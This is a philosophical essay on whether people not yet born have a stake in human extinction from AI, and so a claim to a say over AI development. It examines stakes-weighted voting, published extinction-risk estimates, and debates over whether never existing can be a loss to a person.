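# Future generations' stakes in human extinction and their claim on present AI decisions

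## Why would a stake in human extinction earn anyone a say over AI?

Future generations are the people who do not exist yet but may exist later. Philosophers and political theorists have long argued about what the living owe them, usually over matters such as climate or public debt, where later people would inherit a worse world. Human extinction differs from these cases because everyone alive would lose the rest of their life and nobody would come afterwards. Some of the researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) now say publicly that it could cause human extinction. Democratic theorists have long asked who should have a say in which decisions, and for AI the answer depends on who has something to lose if humanity ends.

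Democratic theorists call the question of who should be included in a vote the boundary problem. One answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whom a decision relevantly affects ought to have influence over it. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) bases this principle on personal autonomy: people should shape their own lives, and where a decision has to be collective, they should at least share in making it. The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which holds that the people whom a law binds should help to make it. If an AI system built by a Californian company could kill a farmer in Kenya, the all-affected principle gives her a claim to a vote on California's laws, while the all-subjected principle gives her no obvious claim because those laws do not bind her.

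Taken literally, that principle would give a vote to people far outside a country's borders. In Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), a collection of working papers, Robert Goodin retells a story from the political scientist Robert Dahl. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because US politics affected them so much. Dahl told readers not to dismiss the joke, though he was plainly uneasy about its implications. Goodin thinks the all-subjected principle, applied consistently, would also extend the vote far beyond today's electorates. David Miller, in the same collection, criticises both principles and prefers to start from political equality and solidarity. Anyone who agrees with Miller needs a different argument for a worldwide say over AI, or will deny that there should be one.

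A right to some say in a decision doesn't settle how large that say should be. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". This is the stakes-proportional principle. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects how well her life goes overall. Feeling strongly about an issue does not increase her stake.

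Suppose three villages, each with a small school, share a council with one councillor per village. Closing a school would badly hurt the people around it and save the other two villages a little money. With equal votes, every school closes by two votes to one. If each councillor's vote is weighted by what the village has at stake, and the loss from a closure is bigger than the other two villages' combined savings, every school stays open. Angell and Huseby use a three-voter case with this structure to argue that weighting votes by stakes leaves people with more power over their own lives.

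Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that anyone with a positive stake should have some power and anyone with no stake should have none. They count any institutional influence as power, including a veto or a right to leave, so a say over AI need not mean a global referendum.

### Equal stakes among the living

On this account, "one person, one vote" is a special case. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes in general elections because citizens have comparable stakes in them. Stakes in extinction look even more clearly comparable. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, describes the outcome he fears as "literally everyone on the planet dying" (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, 2026). Unlike the distant village with a little money to save,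 each of the 8.3 billion people alive would lose the rest of their life. If their stakes are roughly equal, the stakes-proportional principle gives them a roughly equal say.

People's stakes in extinction are only roughly equal, since the young would lose more years than the old. Axel Gosseries, in Bowman's collection, examines the general case for giving elderly voters less weight and finds it initially plausible but open to objections that may be insurmountable. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let a theory of justice determine the size of stakes, so that a given loss could count for more when the person is badly off. Angell and Huseby reject this and look only at how far the decision affects each person. Goodin, with Ana Tanasoca, has proposed giving everyone a fixed total of voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect them, and people would presumably use a good part of it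 on a decision that could kill them. These schemes weight people differently, but none would leave the decision to a few thousand people.

Angell and Huseby leave open whether the all-affected principle applies to private firms, and so whether it gives outsiders a say over what those firms build. Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply their version to any decision, including "pushing the nuclear button", and they count capitalist firms among the places where power is badly distributed. Many people would object that workers and customers deal with a firm voluntarily and can leave. That may hold for an ordinary firm, but it does not apply to extinction, because most of the people who would die never agreed to the risk and could not escape it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that even libertarians normally treat harm to outsiders as a problem.

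Knowing more about AI does not earn anyone a larger say either. John Stuart Mill wanted extra votes for the educated, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject the idea. They argue that expertise helps people judge whether a measure will work but gives them no right to represent other people's interests. Experts may still have more influence, as long as they get it by convincing people. An AI researcher's estimate of the danger is therefore evidence for voters to weigh, and the researcher has one vote like everybody else.

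### Estimates of the risk from AI

There is now a good deal of such evidence, though its quality is uneven. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, warning that both were racing to build systems they could not control. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, backed him up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

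Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a much higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published in TIME on 3 October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and holds that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether that happens. He does not claim the figure is precise, but means it to reflect how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

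A wider group of researchers gave lower numbers in answer to a broader question. In December 2024, AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the results, published in September 2026, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The median for extinction alone should be 10% or less, since the question also covered disempowerment. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and those at the leading companies are probably under-represented.

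*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI that run from under 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom", which explains some of the gap, but hardly a factor of ten thousand. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, takes the spread as a sign that nobody knows. She leans towards the 2023 estimate of a group of practised forecasters, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

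If extinction were the only thing at issue, the disagreement over its probability would not affect who gets a say. Suppose a decision raises the chance of extinction by *p*, and a given person would lose *L* from extinction. Her expected stake is *p* × *L*, and her share of the vote is that figure divided by the sum of everyone's. Because *p* multiplies every term, it cancels, so Irving and LeCun could disagree about *p* and still share out the votes identically.

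It starts to matter once people have other interests in AI. Suppose the rest of anyone's life is worth 100 units. If a company went ahead and humanity survived, a shareholder would gain one extra unit and a bystander would gain none.

| Added chance of extinction | Bystander's expected stake | Shareholder's expected stake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

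In the first two rows, the shared danger is much larger than the private gain, so an equal vote is about right. In the last row, the shareholder's stake is roughly a hundred times the bystander's, and she now does better if the company goes ahead. Stakes determine how much a vote weighs, but each voter still decides how to cast it. Someone who agrees with LeCun therefore has a principled reason to doubt that the whole world should have an equal say over AI, while someone whose estimate is near Hubinger's has very little reason to doubt it.

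For now, the companies that build the most capable systems make these decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026), calls for federal action in the United States had produced little by September 2026, when Reuters and Ipsos polled Americans. In The Irish Times, Véliz complains that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones who decide, which is wrong under the stakes-proportional principle. Giving them a say might well change the outcome. In the poll, 55% of American adults thought slowing AI down would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one. The questions and dates differ, and neither group is close to a representative sample of the world's 8.3 billion people.

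### People who are not yet born

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He reasons that if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is 0.1% of the world's population, so it covers only people who are alive now. Extinction would also mean that future generations never exist, and it is not obvious whether they should be counted in the figure or have a say over AI.

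For any decision, people fall into three groups. Present people are alive when the decision is made. Necessary future people are not yet born but will exist whichever option is chosen, such as a child whose mother is already pregnant, assuming the pregnancy goes well. Contingent people will exist under one option but not another, such as a woman who would be born in 2150 only if humanity lasted that long.

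The unborn child raises no deep difficulty. If extinction came when she was six, she would die, and her loss would be of the same kind as anyone else's, though she cannot vote yet. But if the danger is as near as Irving and Hubinger believe, the only future people who will exist whatever we decide are those born in the few years before extinction could happen. Almost everyone else who might ever live is like the woman of 2150, who would never exist if extinction came first.

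Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that future generations are absent from the decision and hold that others should take their interests into account. That covers people who will exist but cannot take part, but it does not tell us how to treat people whose existence depends on the decision. A stake is the difference between how a person fares under one option and how she fares under the other, and under extinction a woman who would have lived in 2150 has no life that could go well or badly. One could count her welfare under extinction as zero, in which case her stake is the whole worth of the life she would have had. Or one could say that there is nothing to compare, so that she has no stake and the stakes-proportional principle excludes her entirely. Angell and Huseby note that defenders of the all-affected principle must decide whether a person's interests have to be actually, probably or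 only possibly affected. All three versions seem to presuppose that there is a person with interests.

If one future person has a stake in human extinction, so does everyone like her, and together they might outweigh the living. A voting theorem by Brighouse and Fleurbaey makes this possibility hard to dismiss.

The puzzle is specific to extinction, and several well-known forecasts are about something else. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. At that threshold, around 830 million people would die and some 7.5 billion would survive, many of whom would go on to have children. Each person killed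 would lose as much as in an extinction. If only the living count, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people is already nearly as bad as extinction, which would add 83 million deaths, a hundredth of the total. If contingent people count too, that last hundredth matters more than all the rest, because the survivors' descendants would never exist.

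## Can a person lose anything by never existing?

Whether a woman who would be born in 2150 has a stake in human extinction depends on whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, which philosophers call the existential question. The question is about a life of a particular quality, good or bad, rather than the bare fact of being alive. Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* cites an ancient debate on it in the Babylonian Talmud, in which two schools of rabbis argued over whether it would be better for a person not to be created and voted that it would.

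A man born in 1990 who enjoys his life may read about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and feel that he had a narrow escape, since he would never have existed if a nuclear war had killed his parents as children. Pummer's *The Worseness of Nonexistence* mentions a simple argument that starts from such feelings. It holds that people with good lives have reason to be glad that they exist, and that the best explanation is that existing is better for them than never existing. The philosopher Ralf Bader suspects that the argument confuses existing with something else these people have reason to be glad of, which is not having died much earlier. Gladness therefore doesn't settle much, and most of the dispute is about whether it makes sense to compare existing with never existing.

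### The argument that nobody loses

Jan Narveson, who did some of the earliest work on the ethics of creating people, asked whom we would be comparing such a man with. He is not happier than he used to be before he was born. The economist Partha Dasgupta complained in a similar spirit that the unborn are not a class of people with a level of well-being, high, low or nil. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, quote both before turning to John Broome, who gave the worry its standard form. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, break Broome's argument into premises. (This is the same Marc Fleurbaey who, with Brighouse, proposed the stakes-proportional principle.) Applied to the man born in 1990, it runs roughly as follows:

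1. If existing is better for him than never existing, then never existing is worse for him than existing.
2. If never existing is worse for him, it would also have been worse for him had he in fact never existed.
3. Had he never existed, nothing would have been better or worse for him, because there would have been no him.
4. So existing is not better for him than never existing.

If this reasoning is sound, it also implies that a life of constant agony cannot be worse for the person who lives it than never existing.

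In *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, Bykvist (2007) defends each step. He thinks denying premise 1 is as desperate as denying that if one person is taller than another, the other is shorter. He bases premise 2 on what it means to gain from something, which is that things would have gone worse for you without it. He defends premise 3 on the grounds that a harm has to be something a person can suffer, and nobody could be around to suffer never having existed.

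If Broome is right, extinction takes something only from people alive when it happens. But he also thinks that adding a person whose life is good enough makes the world better, though not better for her. The stakes-proportional principle gives power only to people who have something at stake, so a loss to the world that isn't a loss to any person gives no one a claim to power. Someone who thinks a person can't lose anything by never existing can therefore hold both that extinction would be far worse than 8.3 billion deaths and that the unborn have no stake in preventing it.

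The negative answer is much harder to accept when combined with the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine two futures that are equally good for everyone alive now. In one, the people who come later have excellent lives, and in the other, an equal number of different people have hellish lives. If existing can't be better or worse for anyone, neither future is worse for anyone, so the person-affecting view implies that the hellish future is no worse. Most philosophers who face this result give up the person-affecting view, which Broome never held. Others look for the mistake in Broome's argument.

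### Three ways of answering yes

Melinda Roberts rejects premise 3. She gives the example of Nora, whose life is so bad that it would have been better for her never to have existed. Roberts reasons that if Nora had never existed, she would have no properties and therefore zero well-being. This makes stakes easy to calculate. If Nora's life is worth −50, she would have been 50 better off never existing, and if the woman of 2150 would have a life worth 100, extinction would leave her 100 worse off.

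Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that well-being requires being, and that Roberts contradicts herself by saying that Nora has a level of well-being but no properties. Nils Holtug also puts the value of non-existence at zero, and Broome made the related point against him that having no temperature does not make logic colder than the ocean. Bykvist adds that if people who never exist all stand at zero, we could make everyone equal only by bringing the living down to zero too, which is an odd result. These objections look strong, because zero is a point on the scale of how lives go, and Roberts gives no good reason to place someone who has no life on that scale.

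Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also answer yes, but by rejecting premise 2. They treat the claim that existing is better for the man than never existing as a relation between the man, the state in which he lives, and the state in which he never does. The states are abstract, so we can refer to them whether or not they come about, but the man is a concrete person who is there only if he lives. Because he does exist, the relation can hold, and existing is better for him than never existing. If there had been a war in 1962, he would not have existed, and the relation could not have held. They can therefore say that never existing is worse for him while denying that it would have been worse for him if he had never existed. They think premise 2 seems obvious because we are used to comparing outcomes in which the affected person exists either way.

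They still have to explain how one option can be better for a person when she has no well-being in the other. They imagine a guardian angel who cares only about the person in her charge. The angel would prefer that this person have a good life rather than none, and no life rather than a miserable one. On their account, an option is "better for" a person just if one ought to prefer it for her sake. But this preference doesn't establish how much better the option is, which we need to know to measure her stake. In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius assumes that if a person exists under only one option, her stake is all of her welfare in that option.

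Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think never existing can be worse even for someone who never exists, provided we can describe the life she would have had. Suppose that if Horatio Nelson had survived Trafalgar, he would have had another son with Emma Hamilton, and that the son would have had a great life. They find it no more mysterious to say that it is worse for the son not to have been born than to say that it is worse for the Pope not to have married, supposing the marriage would have been a good one. They accept that a person who never exists has no level of well-being. But they hold that some level of well-being in an actual life is just as good for a person as never existing, and that anything above it is a gain. Their account can therefore measure the size of a person's stake in existing without assigning zero well-being to the non-existent, as Roberts does.

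The view that a person can lose something by never existing requires a commitment to people who never exist. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that in ordinary talk a person is a set of possible descriptions, some of which describe states in which she never exists. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that a person can't be an abstract thing of this kind, since abstract things have no bodies and can be neither happy nor sad. Ingmar Persson goes further and holds that people who never exist are merely possible beings for whom never existing is worse than a good life. Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, call this claim seemingly paradoxical.

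Even so, *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022) concludes that Broome's argument proves too much, and that if existing can't be better for a person than never existing, it must be for some other reason. Anyone who thinks a life of nothing but agony is worse for the person living it than never having lived already has reason to doubt one of Broome's premises.

### Good without being better

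Derek Parfit took a middle position. He thought that causing someone to exist can benefit her and that existing can be good for her, but he would not say that existing is better for her than never existing. Bykvist groups Jeff McMahan with Parfit and reaches the same position himself, since his defence of Broome's premises rules out only comparisons between existing and never existing.

His version depends on distinguishing two kinds of benefit, being made better off and receiving something good. Treatment that eases a dying patient's pain without removing it makes her better off, though her condition is still bad for her. Conversely, if someone has to cause you severe pain and chooses the mildest available, she harms you, even though no other choice would have left you better off. So something can be bad for a person without being worse than the alternatives, and Bykvist thinks the same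 holds for good things. A happy life is good for the man born in 1990, and his parents gave him that good by having him, but they did not save him from anything worse.

Bykvist also explains the guardian angel's attitudes. The angel favours her charge's existence if the life would be good, and if it would be terrible, she wants to prevent the bad things in it. Never existing is then like a vaccine, which is good because of what it prevents, except that nobody ever exists to benefit from the protection.

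On the middle answer, someone who cared only about the woman of 2150 would hope that humanity survives, but extinction would not make her worse off, so she has no stake in preventing it. A theorist could include her by redefining stakes to cover any good that a decision would bring to a person, and her stake would then be as large as it is on the affirmative answer. But this changes the principle and needs its own defence. People usually claim a say over a decision because it could leave them worse off, and it is less clear that a good nobody would miss supports the same claim.

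The middle answer also requires that outcomes can be good or bad for people, not just better or worse for them than other outcomes. Rabenberg (2024), in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, argues that no outcome is good or bad for anyone in this sense. If he is right, no life is good for the person who lives it in the sense Bykvist needs, and a defender of the middle answer would have to answer yes or no instead.

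### Dying and never being born

Everyone in this debate can agree that an ordinary death can be bad for the person who dies. Pummer describes Jane, who steps in front of a bus and dies instantly, and who would otherwise have had another 80 years of good life. Her death is worse for her because it deprives her of those years. Broome's argument doesn't apply, because Jane exists at some time under both options, so we can compare her shorter life with the longer one she would have had. Everyone killed in a human extinction would be in Jane's position, so every answer to the question of whether a person can lose anything by never existing gives living people a stake in extinction.

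Lucy, by contrast, never exists. She would have had 80 good years if Jill and Jack had had sex in some highly specific way at 11:39 p.m. on a particular evening. Lucy and Jane miss the same number of good years, but if a person can't lose anything by never existing, only Jane has lost anything.

Pummer argues that the difference between existing briefly and never existing is too small to matter so much. Suppose that being a person means having some property, perhaps certain mental capacities, to a sufficient degree. In one case, something just reaches that degree, is a person for one second, and is then destroyed. In another, it is destroyed just before reaching that degree. In both cases, it would otherwise have gone on to have 80 good years as Lucy. The person who lived for a second lost 80 years, but if never existing is no loss, nobody lost anything in the other case. If the life would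 have lasted 1,080 years, the loss in the first case would be far greater, while the physical difference between the cases would still be tiny. Pummer finds this implausible and concludes that never existing must be worse for Lucy too. He admits that not everyone shares his intuition, and he has to assume that the badness of a death can grow without limit.

Nebel describes a case that supports the opposite conclusion. An asteroid may hit the earth tomorrow and kill everyone. Ziggy is a newly conceived zygote and Addie is twenty, and both will have good lives until eighty if it misses. Many people think the impact would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more years. McMahan attributes this to Addie's strong psychological connections to her future self, which Ziggy lacks. If a death matters less the earlier it comes, its badness may shrink towards nothing as the life lived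 approaches zero. Dying after one second of life would then be almost no loss to Lucy, and never existing would be no loss to her at all.

That removes the jump that troubles Pummer, but it also implies that a newborn would have less at stake in extinction than a twenty-year-old, even though the newborn has more years to lose. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has more reason to take Pummer's argument seriously.

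Some who think a person can lose by never existing still treat that loss differently from a loss to someone who exists. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine that Fiona and Georgina are both ill and only one can be treated. Fiona would gain 70 units of well-being from the treatment and Georgina 69, and fairness seems to require giving them equal chances. If instead neither existed, and we could create either Fiona with 70 units or Georgina with 69, it would not be unfair to Georgina to make sure we created Fiona. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve suspect that the good we do people by creating them may not always have the same moral force as the good we do people who exist anyway, though they don't explain why. A stake in being born could therefore be real and still carry less weight than an equal stake in not dying.

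### A stake that appears only if we survive

If humanity survives, a woman alive in 2150 may look back on the 2020s as a man born in 1990 looks back on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's account, she would be right to think that extinction would have been worse for her. This suggests a compromise for people who want to count future generations but don't believe in merely possible people. It is a form of actualism, the view that the people who matter are those who exist at some time in the world as it actually turns out. If we survive, the woman will have existed, so she will have had a stake in our survival all along, and we ought to have taken it into account.

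This view is hard to apply before the decision is made. A principle that allocates power according to stakes has to set each person's share before the votes are counted, but whether the woman of 2150 has a stake depends on the outcome. If humanity dies out, she never lives, and on this view she was never entitled to anything. If humanity survives, she was entitled to a say, though the decision favored her without it. She could then complain that people gambled with her existence, but if the gamble had failed, she would never have existed to complain.

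Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make a version of this argument against Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. Before the choice, a guardian angel prefers that the person exist, so existing counts as better for her. Once we have irrevocably chosen not to create her, never existing is no longer worse for her. They think it very strange that a decision against someone should make it no longer true that the decision was worse for her.

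Bykvist finds a similar fault in rules for action. Suppose it is wrong to do what is worse for someone and better for no one, and that a terrible life is worse for a person than never existing, but only if the person exists. If you create a miserable man, you act wrongly. If you don't create him, it is false that creating him would have been wrong, since there is nobody for whom it would have been worse. You would have to know what you were going to do before you could work out what you ought to do, which would leave you nothing to deliberate about. A government deciding how much risk of extinction from AI to accept would face the same problem if the stakes of the unborn depended on its choice.

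We can make the stake count before the person exists. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz face a related difficulty in comparing a future containing only us with one that also contains people whose lives are hellish. If we choose not to create these people, nobody exists for whom our choice was better, so a strict person-affecting view implies that the choice was not better. They adopt a wider rule, based on one of Holtug's, that counts anyone who would exist in either outcome. If we use the same rule for stakes, the woman of 2150 counts now, because she would exist if humanity survived. Someone might want to widen the rule only for miserable lives, which is the asymmetry in the ethics of creating people.

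An actualist can reject the wider rule, but will then struggle to explain why it is better not to create people whose lives would be hellish. Accepting the rule means giving weight to a stake that nobody will ever have had if humanity dies out. That seems tolerable when judging which outcome is better, since we often compare outcomes that never happen. It is less comfortable as a reason to give someone power, because if humanity dies out, a proxy who had voted on behalf of the woman of 2150 would have represented no one, unless Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are right that people can lose by never existing.

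The answers can be compared using the example of a woman whose life would be worth 100 units, where a life worth zero is no better or worse for her than never existing.

| Answer to the existential question | Her stake if humanity survives and she is born | Her stake if humanity dies out first |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (Broome) | None | None |
| Middle (Parfit, McMahan, Bykvist) | None, although her life is good for her | None |
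| Affirmative (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz) | 100 | None, unless we also count people who would have existed |
| Affirmative (Roberts; Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve) | 100 | 100 |

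## Would the unborn outvote the living?

If the woman of 2150 has a stake in human extinction, so does everyone else who would live if humanity survived, and the stakes-proportional principle gives each of them some power. How much they could do with that power depends on the rule that turns stakes into votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a theorem about one such rule.

### What votes weighted by stakes add up to

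Let I(x) be how well off a voter is under option x. In a choice between x and y, the weight of their vote is the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)), where f is a function that can give extra weight to the interests of badly off people. Everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and the option with the greater total weight of votes wins. By the theorem, voting this way on every pair of options ranks them by the sum of f(I) over all voters.

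Option x beats y when the people who gain from x have more total weight than the people who lose. Each person's weight is the size of her gain or loss, so x wins exactly when the gains add up to more than the losses, which means the sum is greater under x than under y.

The simplest f leaves every welfare figure unchanged, so the option with the greatest total welfare wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow any concave f, meaning one that rises more slowly the better off a person already is. If f is the square root, someone whose welfare rises from 1 to 4 and someone whose welfare rises from 100 to 121 each have a vote of weight 1, although the second gains seven times as much.

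Under ordinary majority voting, option A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, a problem known as the Condorcet paradox. The weighted rule avoids this. The figures in this example show how well off three voters would be under each of three options.

| Voter | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Cara | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 9 |

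If each voter has one vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. With weighted votes, A beats B by 7 to 6, B beats C by 6 to 4, and A beats C by 9 to 6. Each margin equals the difference between the two options' totals, so the weighted results can't form a cycle.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we would need a vote even if we could measure everyone's stakes precisely. A person's stake shows how much the choice matters to her but not which side she is on, so we couldn't work out the best option from stakes alone. We often know roughly how much is at stake for people without knowing what they want, and we learn that from the vote.

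### Votes for people who may never exist

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem assumes a fixed set of voters. In his chapter of Bowman's collection, Arrhenius extends it to choices that affect who will exist. He gives each future person a guardian angel, who votes for whatever is best for that one person. This is an idealisation, and who could do the job in reality is a separate question. He makes six assumptions:

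1. Everyone who can vote has a vote weighted by her stake.
2. Everyone else, including every future person, has a guardian angel, whose vote has the weight of that person's stake.
3. A person's stake in a choice between two options is the size of the difference between her welfare under one and her welfare under the other.
4. If she exists under only one of the options, her stake is all of her welfare under that option.
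5. People who vote for themselves vote for the option that is better for them.
6. The options face each other in pairs, and the one with the greater weight of votes wins.

The third assumption leaves out f, so extra welfare counts the same whoever receives it. The fourth needs a scale of welfare with a real zero. If someone exists under both options, we only need the difference between her two welfare levels, so it doesn't matter where the scale starts. If she exists under only one, her stake is her distance from zero, so an arbitrary zero would make her voting weight arbitrary. Arrhenius adds that the fifth assumption can be weaker, since the result still holds if some people vote for the general good instead of their own.

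Suppose we are choosing between futures X and Y, and the affirmative answer to the existential question is right. Each person who exists in both futures votes for the one in which their welfare is higher, with a weight equal to the difference. If a person would exist only in X, their angel votes for X if the life would be good and for Y if it would be bad, with a weight equal to how good or bad it would be. The same rule applies, with X and Y switched, to people who would exist only in Y. X's lead over Y is therefore the total welfare in X minus the total welfare in Y. This gives the same ranking as total utilitarianism, or the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains.

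The total view has an implication that Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one future holds 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another holds 2 trillion different people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each. The total view favors the second future because its total welfare is 2 trillion, compared with 1 trillion for the first. Arrhenius points out that, on this view, if the second group is big enough, its interests also outweigh those of living people who would lose a great deal.

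On the negative answer, contingent people have nothing at stake. Their angels abstain or vote at random, so the people who exist under both options decide. Arrhenius concludes that "present people will rule the world", since most future people are contingent in some choice or other. The middle answer leads to the same result because it also gives contingent people no stake.

The negative answer also brings back the circles that the theorem was meant to rule out. For example, three futures, X, Y and Z, could be equally good for everyone alive now. Ada would exist only in X and Y and be better off in X. Bo would exist only in Y and Z and be better off in Y. Cy would exist only in Z and X and be better off in Z. Ada is the only future person in both X and Y, so X beats Y. In the same way, Y beats Z because of Bo, and Z beats X because of Cy. This circle is possible because the set of voters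 changes with each comparison, so the margins no longer come from a single set of totals.

If the unborn would outvote the living, the earlier objection about measuring stakes also returns. An angel has to know how much a choice matters to the person she represents and whether it helps or harms them, and nobody learns anything from her vote. An election in which angels hold most of the weight is a calculation of total welfare. That doesn't make the calculation wrong, but a defender can't claim for it the respect we owe to a decision because people made it themselves.

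### Launching an AI system now or later

In an invented case, 8 billion living people have 40 years left each and must decide whether to launch a powerful AI system now or delay it. Launching now carries a 10% risk of extinction but adds 20 years to every living person's life if humanity survives. Delay carries a 1% risk, and the benefits come too late for anyone now alive. People born later would live for 80 years either way if humanity survives. If extinction happens, it happens at once. To keep the arithmetic simple, the case also assumes that the same people would be born later whichever option is chosen, which is doubtful.

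Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove their theorem for options with known outcomes. We can extend it to gambles if we measure each person's interest in an option as her expected years of life under it. The option with the greater total of expected years then wins.

| | Launch now | Delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Expected years for each living person | 0.90 × 60 = 54 | 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 | 14.4 for launch |
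| Expected years for each possible future person | 0.90 × 80 = 72 | 0.99 × 80 = 79.2 | 7.2 for delay |

The 8 billion people alive all vote for launch, each with a weight of 14.4, for a total of 115.2 billion. If possible future people get no vote, nobody votes for delay. If they get one, each future life adds 7.2 to the votes for delay, so delay wins if survival would lead to more than 16 billion future lives (115.2 billion ÷ 7.2).

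Giving priority to the badly off moves this threshold but doesn't change the overall conclusion much. If f is the square root, the threshold falls to about 7 billion lives when we apply f to the years in each possible outcome before averaging, and rises to about 20 billion when we average first.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. The argument depends on the future being very large. The paper's most cautious estimate is 100 trillion future lives, assuming that humanity stays on Earth, lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and has 10 billion lives in each century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same number from a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, cites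 an estimate that about 100 billion people have ever lived.

Greaves and MacAskill's other figures are larger because they include some chance that humanity settles space or that conscious digital minds come to exist. They argue that the largest scenarios account for most of any average. If the baseline is 10 billion people per century for a million years, a 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of 1 trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about a hundred.

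| Greaves and MacAskill's estimate | Expected future lives | Votes for delay against votes for launch |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 6,250 to 1 |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 62.5 million to 1 |
| Main | 10²⁴ | 62.5 trillion to 1 |

Newberry, whose scenarios they use, gives an even larger figure, about 10³⁰, and still about 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions about settling space. Someone who distrusts small chances of enormous numbers can ignore all of these figures except the first row. Even that row is more than the argument needs, which is 16 billion future lives, or about 160 years of births at 10 billion per century. If every century after this one carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to complete four more centuries, and the roughly 40 billion people born in them would still outvote the living. The living would outvote future people only if the risk were above about 38%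 per century.

The rule would also forbid much smaller gambles. When the extra risk is small, the living gain about 20 years each, a total of 160 billion, and each future person loses 80 years multiplied by the extra risk. With 100 trillion future lives, the losses to the unborn exceed the gains to the living whenever launching adds more than about one chance in 50,000 of extinction. The rule would therefore forbid the launch even if the true danger were half of LeCun's upper limit of one chance in 10,000. On the negative answer, someone with LeCun's view could easily recommend launching.

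### Does it matter if the living lose the vote?

Arrhenius notes that one could consider this result absurd and therefore reject the idea of representing future people. If they can crowd out our influence, representing them may look like the opposite of democracy, and he cites Lars Bergström for the view that the two are fundamentally at odds. But Arrhenius thinks we could also treat the result as a new reason, based partly on democratic intuitions, to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

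Losing a vote isn't undemocratic in itself. A small country in a world government would lose many votes, and the stakes-proportional principle would allow this if others had more at stake. It also isn't obviously absurd for 100 trillion people to ask 8 billion to give up 20 extra years of life so that the 100 trillion are more likely to live at all. The Repugnant Conclusion is a better candidate for showing that the principle leads to absurd results, since there the angels vote for a future in which everyone is worse off than the people they displace.

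A more serious worry is that almost no generation would be in control. When the woman of 2150 is alive, the angels voting for everyone born after her will outvote her generation too. If humanity lasts a million years, the same will happen to almost every generation until close to the end. If the all-affected principle rests on personal autonomy, as Angell and Huseby hold, it is hard to see whose autonomy this would serve. But the worry only arises where the interests of the living and the unborn conflict. If an AI system endangers the living and benefits none of them, they and the angels will vote the same way.

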